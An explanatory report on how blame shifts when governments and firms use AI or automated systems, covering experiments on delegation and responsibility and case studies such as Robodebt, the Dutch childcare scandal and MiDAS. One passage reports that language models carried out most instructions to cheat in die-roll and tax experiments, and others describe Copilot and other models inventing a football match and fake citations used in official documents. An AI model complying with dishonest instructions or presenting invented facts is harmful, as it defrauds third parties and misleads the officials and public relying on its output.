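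Blame, responsibility and punishment are also different things, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others. A tenant might hold the housing agency responsible for repaying her lost rent without thinking that anyone there behaved badly. Or she might blame the director but see no point in punishing him. Ozer and colleagues found no effect on willingness to vote for a judge, even among people who blamed the judge more for following an algorithm.

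Intent explains the hiring results well, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Whether a rejected applicant suffered discrimination often depends on why somebody rejected her, and people doubt that an algorithm has motives. Someone can miscalculate an allowance without any bad motive. If intent were the whole explanation, a machine should reduce blame more for discrimination than for ordinary errors. However, the Dutch experiment found no reduction for discrimination, and the Chinese one found a reduction for errors.

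Much of the conflict between the hiring and Dutch studies can be explained by who or what participants were judging. In the hiring studies, using an algorithm most clearly reduced outrage at the discriminatory act. Outrage at the company was similar whether a human or an algorithm had discriminated, and the Dutch study also found similar results for the public organisation. People may find an algorithm's bias less offensive than a bigot's and still expect the organisation to answer for it. The Chinese result does not fit this pattern, because participants there were judging the authorities themselves. It is the best evidence that governments can benefit from blaming AI, and the study should be repeated elsewhere.

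### When the law rules out blaming the AI

A court cannot order software to pay compensation, so any share of the fault that people assign to it has to be reassigned to someone else or go uncompensated. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about generative AI, such as one in which a system deleted a business's files. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company operating the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one story. One participant assigned 65% to the AI and none to the company, reasoning that the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

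The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. Three participants had first given the same figures: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One added the AI's 15% to the company's share. Another spread it over all three parties, roughly in proportion to their shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's from 40% to 30%.

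Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 divisions, and in 71 of these they moved at least part of it to the victim or the user. Much of that was only rescaling, as with the second participant. On a stricter measure that allows for rescaling, participants still shifted extra fault to the victim or user in 26 of 95 divisions. The harms were private accidents, and people judging a benefits decision don't have to divide blame into percentages. But if the pattern holds in government, reminding people that software cannot be guilty will not necessarily lead them to blame the agency. Some may instead blame the caseworker who used the system, whom Elish would call a moral crumple zone, or the tenant who sent her documents late.

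Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found that participants who saw more of a mind in AI were only slightly more inclined to blame it, and the link could have been due to chance. This does not refute Joo, because they asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, while Joo measured what people thought of the particular AI in each story.

### Feeling that nobody is in control

People can also lose confidence in a government without deciding whom to blame. Wuttke and colleagues studied this in a preregistered experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each read descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions officials did the work, while others said that AI did routine tasks and mentioned its benefits. A third set added a risk: that government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody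 could see how it reached them.

Describing only the benefits of AI made the state seem more efficient and raised trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. It also increased the feeling of lost control from 4.1 to about 4.5. The researchers measured this feeling partly by asking whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" made the decisions that affected participants' lives.

Naming a risk had a much larger effect. The sense of lost control rose to about 5.4 whichever risk participants read about, and trust fell below its level for the human officials. About two-thirds or more of participants wanted the state to use less AI. The most striking result was among those who read that AI could become indispensable, 82% of whom scored above the midpoint on lost control, compared with 45% of those who read about officials. The descriptions stated these risks as facts and mentioned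 no safeguards, so the results show how people react to a warning. They may react less strongly to using such a service.

The experiment did not measure blame, but it points to a problem for government that a study of blame could miss. Voters who think the software made a particular error might not blame the minister for it, but they might still believe that nobody they elected is in charge. The hiring studies hint at the same problem, since participants were angrier with a company for using an algorithm even before they knew of any harm.

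### What a short story cannot show about a scandal

Participants in these experiments usually know from the first paragraph what went wrong and whether a machine was involved. In a real scandal, people may dispute those facts. An agency may deny for years that its software makes mistakes, and the public may learn about the software and the victims at the same time. Anger at the denial could then outweigh any sympathy the agency would have gained by blaming the machine. The judge in the drunk-driving story never makes an excuse, so that experiment did not test how voters would react to one.

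Real cases also involve journalists, opposition politicians and people who describe what happened to them. Tao and colleagues found that people blamed the authorities more when they were told how deserving the victims were, and news coverage often provides such details. People's reactions to a story about one mistake may not predict how they react when the same rule has harmed thousands, which is harder to dismiss as bad luck or bad character than a single official's errors.

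Most participants had nothing at stake. Bigman and colleagues note that they studied observers instead of the targets of discrimination, who may respond differently. In their British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but among women the difference was smaller and not quite statistically significant. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests caution in using the average citizen's reaction to predict how a refused claimant will feel, since the claimant has to decide whether to appeal.

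An experimenter can also tell everyone truthfully who built the algorithm and what it did. In a dispute with a housing agency, the agency holds that information. It can announce that "the system" made an error without saying who chose the threshold, so tenants can't blame that person unless they find out another way.

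## Do officials take less responsibility when a machine has done the work?

A tenant may never learn who set the threshold that stopped her money, but the officials involved usually know their own part, and they are likely to work more carefully if they still regard the outcome as theirs. If the housing agency gives its caseworkers a system that drafts decisions, a caseworker could take less responsibility in three ways. She could hand it the cases she would rather not decide, check its drafts less closely than her own, or come to think, or at least tell her manager, that a wrong refusal was the system's mistake. Any of these can happen without the others. She might check every line and still blame the system for what she missed, or skip the check and accept the blame.

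Officials can check less without feeling any less responsible. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the effort of checking against what they personally gain from it. In the model, some workers delegate too much and check too little for the institution's purposes, even though they have no automation bias or other bias. If one draft in 50 is wrong and each check takes six minutes, a caseworker spends five hours checking for every error she finds. If her manager judges her by how many files she closes, she has a reason to stop checking.

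### Handing over a hard choice

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a real choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. They paid out one donation in ten. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. Those who delegated never learned the outcome.

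In the first study, of 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when they could use an AI and 6.75% when they could use a person. In a second study, with samples chosen to resemble the German and American populations, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. On a five-point scale, people who delegated reported about three-quarters of a point less responsibility than people who decided themselves, and a further quarter of a point less if they delegated to an AI. But people who cared less about the decision to begin with may have been more likely to delegate.

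Hüholt and Szech think that people exaggerate the AI's abilities to justify giving it the decision. Participants who could delegate a real donation to an AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical. Ratings of a human delegate did not differ in this way. The difference is small, and the reasons participants gave in the first study suggest a simpler explanation, that they expected the AI to decide better. Based on the published percentages, 30 people chose the AI for that reason, while only one chose a person for it. Handing over responsibility was the reason for 13 people who delegated to the AI and 12 who delegated to a person. If those answers are sincere, most of the extra delegation to the AI came from confidence in it, which an agency could correct by telling staff how often the system is wrong.

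In the second study, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. If officials behave the same way, they will give the machine their hardest cases, although agencies usually plan to give it the routine ones.

### Asking for a result without saying how

An official can also use a machine to get something done without ordering it openly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others instructed a simple program to report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, about 50% when they chose example data to train the program, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy"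 and "maximize profit".

Someone who writes a rule to report a six after rolling a two has to state the lie explicitly. Turning the dial towards profit has a similar effect but is easier to deny. The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest. Anyone who picked a setting near the honest one, perhaps without much thought, counted as a partial cheat.

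When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to people and to language models. In a similar tax experiment, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people 85.0%. People and language models differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. All four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

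In the housing case, a director who wanted to cut spending would normally have to approve a rule that counts four payments in six months as regular support. If he instead told an AI agent to reduce overpayments, the agent might arrive at the same rule, and he could say he never chose it. He would also have fewer caseworkers who might object.

Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern. Their experiments therefore show what people were willing to request, but not whether they felt less responsible for it. Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more in a group game when they acted through artificial agents.

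### An AI employee on the organisation chart

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied people who review work that a machine has supposedly done. They surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers at private firms, 23% of whom said their firm listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow chart. One manager said of the AI's mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

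About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the results from the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions containing planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the stated author differed. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

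The researchers scored accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of planted errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Managers could also ask for a second reviewer, which earned them money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and cost them money if they had caught most. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system. The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when managers read "AI employee" instead of "AI tool".

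| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on chart | AI agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Requests for a second review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability given to themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Large changes appeared only among managers whose firms already had AI agents on the chart. Their accuracy score fell 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37, and their requests for a second review rose from 50% to about 72%.

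Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the extra requests to Fortune (2026) as "passing the buck", but they may have been reasonable. Under the "AI employee" label, these managers caught only about 30% of the planted errors, so given how the study paid them, asking for help was usually the right choice. Their requests also matched their actual performance better than under the "AI tool" label. In a benefits office, a second review would help only if the second reviewer had time to read the file.

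The result for this subgroup needs to be replicated. If 23% of those who finished came from firms with AI agents on the chart, only about 60 saw each label, and experiments that small tend to overstate any effect they detect. The evidence on accountability is the weakest, because the difference between the two kinds of firm was significant only at the 10% level. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels but could not randomly assign managers to firms. Firms with AI agents on the chart were larger and more often in technology or finance, although neither size nor industry produced the same pattern when tested separately.

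Besides the job title, the descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the "AI tool" group had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had worked for its manager for six months. Some managers may have checked less because they assumed that the AI employee had proved reliable. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and accuracy did not fall for Alex's drafts.

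Some summaries made the finding sound much more general. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from BCG, the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, reported that managers found 18% fewer errors. It did not mention the subgroup or the lack of an overall effect, and neither did Kropp, Bedard and colleagues on the web page of the firm's research institute. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, did report that the overall differences were insignificant. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covered a July 2026 version of the study, noted that the label barely mattered for most managers and repeated the 16% figure for the subgroup.

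On this evidence, calling an AI an employee may weaken checks on its work in organisations that already treat AI agents as staff, but it has little effect where nobody takes the title seriously.

### When people take more of the responsibility

Another set of experiments seems to contradict the finding on accountability. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,801 people stories about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. The stories did not indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

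In the last of the four studies, observers gave 64 out of 100 points of responsibility to a human who worked with an AI and 55 to one who worked with another human. Participants who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 56 points when they worked with an AI and 45 when they worked with a human. In the other studies, people also assigned the human 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. Participants' belief that the AI had less freedom to choose explained part of the difference, but how much of a mind they saw in it did not.

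Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool. Both findings could be correct if people take the most responsibility for a tool's work, less for an AI colleague's, and least for a human colleague's. The estimates from Wiles and colleagues roughly fit this order for most managers. In firms without AI agents on the organisation chart, managers assigned themselves about 7 points more responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a human employee's. In firms with AI agents on the chart, they assigned themselves about 15 points less. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that people keep responsibility while an AI seems like a closely controlled assistant, and give it up once their organisation treats the AI as a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their effect reverses when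 an AI has broad authority.

The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and their participants only imagined working at a bank. A real loan officer who could lose her job by admitting fault might answer differently. The slider also didn't let participants blame anyone else, such as the bank's managers or the software vendor. If officials do accept extra responsibility when they work with AI, they can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little control over.

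### Judges who follow a recommendation

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used court records of about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013 to study how real judges responded to a much simpler system. Court staff used a checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 for the risk of rearrest or of missing a court date. They could then tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low-risk or moderate-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same.

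Before the law, judges waived money bail in about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. After it, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. The risk levels may have caused some of the increase, since the law also required judges to consider them. To allow for this, Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk boundary with those just above it, before and after the law, and estimated how often judges had already been using the risk levels. By her estimate, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases.

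Albright explains the change by what happens to judges who make mistakes. A judge who waives bail looks careless if the defendant is rearrested, but if the judge requires bail and the defendant stays in jail, any mistake stays hidden. A recommendation gives a lenient judge some protection. According to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, Albright thinks that some of the blame may then go to the legislature. So even if she is right, the judges could blame the lawmakers who had told them how to use the checklist, and were not treating the checklist itself as an actor.

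The records cannot confirm this explanation because they do not show how responsible the judges felt. Judges may have followed the legislature's policy out of respect for it, or because overriding it required a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In the abstract for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright is more cautious and refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". The protection from blame may also be partly imaginary, since Americans who read about a judge's fatal mistake did not blame the judge less when the judge had followed an algorithm.

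Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The judges may have wanted to use the recommendation as an excuse if something went wrong, but a wish to look tough would also explain the change.

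A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The incarceration finding is compatible with Albright's result, because waiving bail for someone who would have paid it does not change who is in jail. But because judges varied so much, an average can hide many who ignored the recommendations.

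### Would civil servants behave the same way?

Judges are an imperfect guide to how caseworkers would behave, because they decide cases under their own names and no superior can order them to reach a particular result. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment all worked for private firms, and most of the other participants were members of the public. Civil servants have superiors who may overrule them and duties they have sworn or agreed to uphold, and tribunals may review their decisions.

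The hierarchy could make the effects stronger, because a formal post may matter more in the kind of office Weber described than in a firm. If managers check less because their organisation treats an AI agent as staff, accuracy might fall further in an agency that gives its agent an official post. On the other hand, the public service bargain already lets officials pass much of the responsibility upwards. If a caseworker felt little responsibility for refusals before the system arrived, a survey would find no change, although the tenant would still have nobody to ask about the refusal.

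Appeals should encourage more careful checking. Wiles and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people examine evidence more closely when they expect to have to justify their judgement. A caseworker who expects a tribunal to read her file therefore has an incentive to check it carefully. That incentive is weaker if few claimants appeal, and it hardly applies to mistaken grants, because the people who receive them have no reason to appeal.

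An oath might stop an official from ordering something plainly unlawful. It would probably be less effective when the official gives the machine only a goal, because nobody then has to write down the unlawful rule. This is a guess based on the dice experiment, which did not test an oath.

A large benefits agency could test these possibilities on its own staff. It would install the same drafting system in every office, but choose at random which offices call it a tool and which give it a name, a line manager and a place on the staff chart. Six months later, caseworkers would review drafts in which researchers had planted errors. The drafts would be for closed cases, so no claimant could lose money. A random half of the caseworkers would know in advance that a retired tribunal judge might question them about their reasons.

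The researchers would study delegation by letting caseworkers choose which further cases to pass to the system. They would measure checking by recording which documents each caseworker opened and how many errors she caught. They would also ask for separate ratings of how responsible the caseworker, her manager and the system were, and could record whom each caseworker named when the judge asked who had made the decision.

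If caseworkers' accuracy scores varied as much as those of the managers in Wiles and colleagues' study, about 150 caseworkers for each label would give the agency an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point fall. The agency would need more than that because colleagues in the same office tend to work alike. It would need roughly four times as many to test whether expecting to be questioned removes an effect of that size. If accuracy fell only among caseworkers who expected no questions, the agency could keep the AI on the chart and question staff about a random sample of their decisions. If it fell in both groups, the agency should go back to calling the system a tool.

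## Who answered when automated government decisions went wrong?

Researchers who plant an error in a document know its source, but an inquiry into a real system that harmed thousands of people may need years and legal powers to find out who chose the rule, what officials said about the software, who was penalized and who compensated the victims. Official inquiries and courts have answered most of these questions for three older systems: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefits, and Michigan's MiDAS. Only the Dutch system used a model that learned from past cases.

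### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. Tax records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as real income.

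In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A café worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. The café then closes, and she is out of work for the other 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
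|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Averaged earnings | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit due on the average | None claimed | A$150 |

On the averaged figures, she was overpaid A$350 in each fortnight out of work, or A$4,550 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$5,005, although she declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging works for someone whose earnings are the same every fortnight. An expert report for the later public inquiry, summarised in Austaxpolicy, pointed out that many people on benefits have earnings that vary, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

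Robodebt did not use AI. Its arithmetic was fixed, and the inquiry called the software "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed in place until people changed them (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, complained that people were unfairly blaming AI for ordinary human decisions applied on a large scale (Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*).

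Robodebt operated on a new scale. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, compared it with earlier practice in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year and contacted the person or the employer before claiming that a debt existed. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the tax figure themselves.

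Answering the department's letters could be very hard. The department asked about earnings from up to five years before, but its website told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In trials, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

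### Who chose averaging, and what they said about it

Staff at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, devised the scheme in 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with it. A memo to ministers in February 2015 therefore warned that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the memo on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the new legislation.

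Less than two weeks later, the proposal drafted for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the government would assess income the same way as before. Cabinet approved a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved had believed the plan no longer relied on averaging.

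By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many mistaken debts. Ministers insisted that nothing about the computer system had changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. Blaming a faulty system would at least have given them a reason to stop it. According to a passage of the Royal Commission's report quoted by North Coast Voices, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, and his office publicised large, legitimate debts without giving the same attention to mistaken ones. This made it look as if the system worked.

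Their best support came from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. A senior official misled him about the legal advice, and in April 2017 he reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had. The arithmetic was roughly right, but the information was not enough to prove a debt. Ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. The government refused a Senate committee's recommendation to halt the program immediately, as iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program* reported at the time.

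Front-line staff sometimes blamed the computer. *Robodebt* (barnoldlaw, 2022), which reproduces a Senate committee chapter, describes a woman with a brain injury who had appealed against her debt. The agency had noted on her file that collection should pause, but the collection calls continued. Staff first told her adviser that the calls were probably a scam, and later that "the computer is initiating these calls and they can't be overridden". If that was true, the people who built the system had not included a way to stop the calls.

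People who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won because it found that an average could not prove what they had earned in a given fortnight. The department recalculated the debts in those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and nobody asked for a final version. Only two Federal Court cases made the government address whether averaging was lawful. The government avoided a ruling in the first by recalculating the woman's debt as zero. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, it accepted a court declaration in November 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt.

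The politicians then blamed their departments. *‘It’s unfathomable’* (Bajkowski, 2023) reports that Tudge told the Royal Commission he had relied on his department not to break the law. Morrison also held officials responsible, saying that ministers must be able to rely on the advice they receive (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*). The excuse has some merit, since officials did conceal the legal problem, but it is weaker after January 2017, when newspapers were reporting that the debts were often wrong.

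### Penalties and payments in Australia

Public service investigators examined 16 people and found that 12 had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission named two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Campbell failed to get legal advice and let averaging resume in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that it could produce inaccurate debts. Leon misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman and was slow to act on the Solicitor-General's advice. Neither could receive a penalty because both had left the public service.

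The other ten remain anonymous. Four still worked for the public service and received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. (The commission's *Executive summary* reports that all four were penalised, but its statement mentions that one retired before the penalty could take effect.) Officials who had resigned or retired must disclose the finding if they apply to return within five years. Leaving therefore protected officials more than any argument about the software did. The investigators also concluded that no single person was accountable for the scheme, according to AAP's *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*, although they had found that a dozen people had each done something wrong.

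The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. In March 2026 it found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* names Morrison and Campbell among them. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the report cleared him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet.

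The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Witnesses must answer its questions. In return, the law prevents prosecutors from using the answers against them, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC thought there was too little evidence for a conviction without those answers. This rule helped to establish what happened but made punishment less likely. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission had also recommended investigations by the federal police and other bodies. All of those investigations had finished by the time the government released the chapter in 2026, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

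The victims received much more from the state than from any individual. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action brought them a further A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers reopened that settlement after more evidence emerged, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to an average of around A$3,800 each. The lawyers expected to pay fixed sums between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

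### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive a large allowance in advance and must pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority demanded the whole allowance back if a parent lacked proof of payment for even a small part of their share. For example, if childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and a mother could prove she had paid €1,800 of her €2,000 share, the authority could demand the full €10,000. A proportionate rule would have reduced her allowance by about €167.

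The tax authority also used a risk classification model to score applications, and its staff checked those with the highest scores. Analysts had trained the model on earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, so it was a learning system. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

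Officials selected some of the victims without using the model. In one well-known investigation, they suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the allowances of hundreds of families who used it. They assumed that about 80% of the parents in such groups were at fault. The model could make a foreign parent more likely to be investigated, but people had chosen both the 80% assumption and the ruinous repayment rule. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents were harmed, but the repayment rule would have been just as harsh.

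Officials argued that the law left them no choice, so they had little need to blame the algorithm. The country's highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019, when it held that the authority could demand less. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, described the affair as unprecedented injustice and criticised ministers, civil servants, judges and parliament itself, which had passed the law and demanded toughness on fraud. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had written in March 2017 that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In December 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensation.

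The junior minister for taxation resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but an election was only two months away. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government as well. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. They reasoned that the tax authority was immune as part of the state, and they found no grounds to suspect individual officials of the alleged crimes.

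The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. Those with larger losses had to go through further assessments, for which they again had to produce old paperwork, this time to show how much damage the state had done. These assessments left many waiting for years.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began processing unemployment claims in October 2013. The state's unemployment agency had bought it from private contractors for about US$47 million. According to court records in *Cahoo v. SAS*, a lawsuit by people the agency had accused of fraud, the software compared claims with employers' records and applied fixed rules, with no learning system in the fraud decisions. One rule, called income spreading, divided a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly among the weeks. Australia began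 making the same mistake two years later in Robodebt.

The consequences of a mismatch were harsher than in Australia. MiDAS sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If they did not reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud with no official involved. They then owed the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times its value, so someone who had received US$3,000 might owe US$15,000 before interest. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

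The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that about 93% were wrong. Findings in which staff took some part were also often wrong, though less often. The state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017. No one was prosecuted, and the courts did not hold any individual official liable.

In court, the state's lawyers barely defended the software. They argued that the victims had sued too late and that the state constitution did not let them claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, the latter by four votes to three. The state then settled for US$20 million, in addition to about US$21 million that it had already refunded. If one more justice had sided with the state in 2022, the victims would have received refunds but no damages for lost homes or ruined credit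 records.

### A football match that never happened

Language models have led to a different kind of case, in which the mistake is a false statement and officials have to decide whether to admit its source. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match against Aston Villa, on advice from West Midlands Police. The police report mentioned trouble at an earlier game between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

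The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a committee of MPs that the force did not use AI and that an officer had found the match through a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this and apologised to the committee. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant based on a language model. Two days later the home secretary told parliament that she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired that week.

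He could have made Copilot a scapegoat from the start, but he first denied that it had played any part. When he did name it, the correction made him look worse, because he had misinformed MPs about his own force. Nor was Copilot the whole explanation. The police inspectorate's review found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured, and had exaggerated the danger from Maccabi's supporters while understating the danger to them. Anyone could have caught the invented match by looking up the club's fixtures, but an officer who wanted the ban had less reason to check.

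### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over US$100 million. Scholarly associations sued and obtained evidence that staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining those terms. They asked for answers that began with yes or no and were under 120 characters. The cancellation letters carried the name of the endowment's acting chairman, who had left much of the selection to DOGE.

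This case comes closer than any of the others to an official handing a judgement to a machine, but people still chose the question and decided that a project should lose its funding if the answer was "yes". In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional. The government had tried to distance itself from the classifications by attributing them to ChatGPT. She rejected this argument because the government had chosen to use ChatGPT.

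### Invented sources in official documents

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or references embarrassed governments. Officials explain such errors in very different ways. When journalists found in May 2025 that a White House report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, the press secretary called the problem "formatting issues". South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it contained invented references. He said the drafters had probably used AI without checking its output, and promised consequences for those responsible.

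Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from the judge in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. The department published the report without noticing the errors, and an academic who read it found them. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model, and maintained that the findings still stood. It refunded A$98,000, a little over a fifth of the fee, according to The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026).

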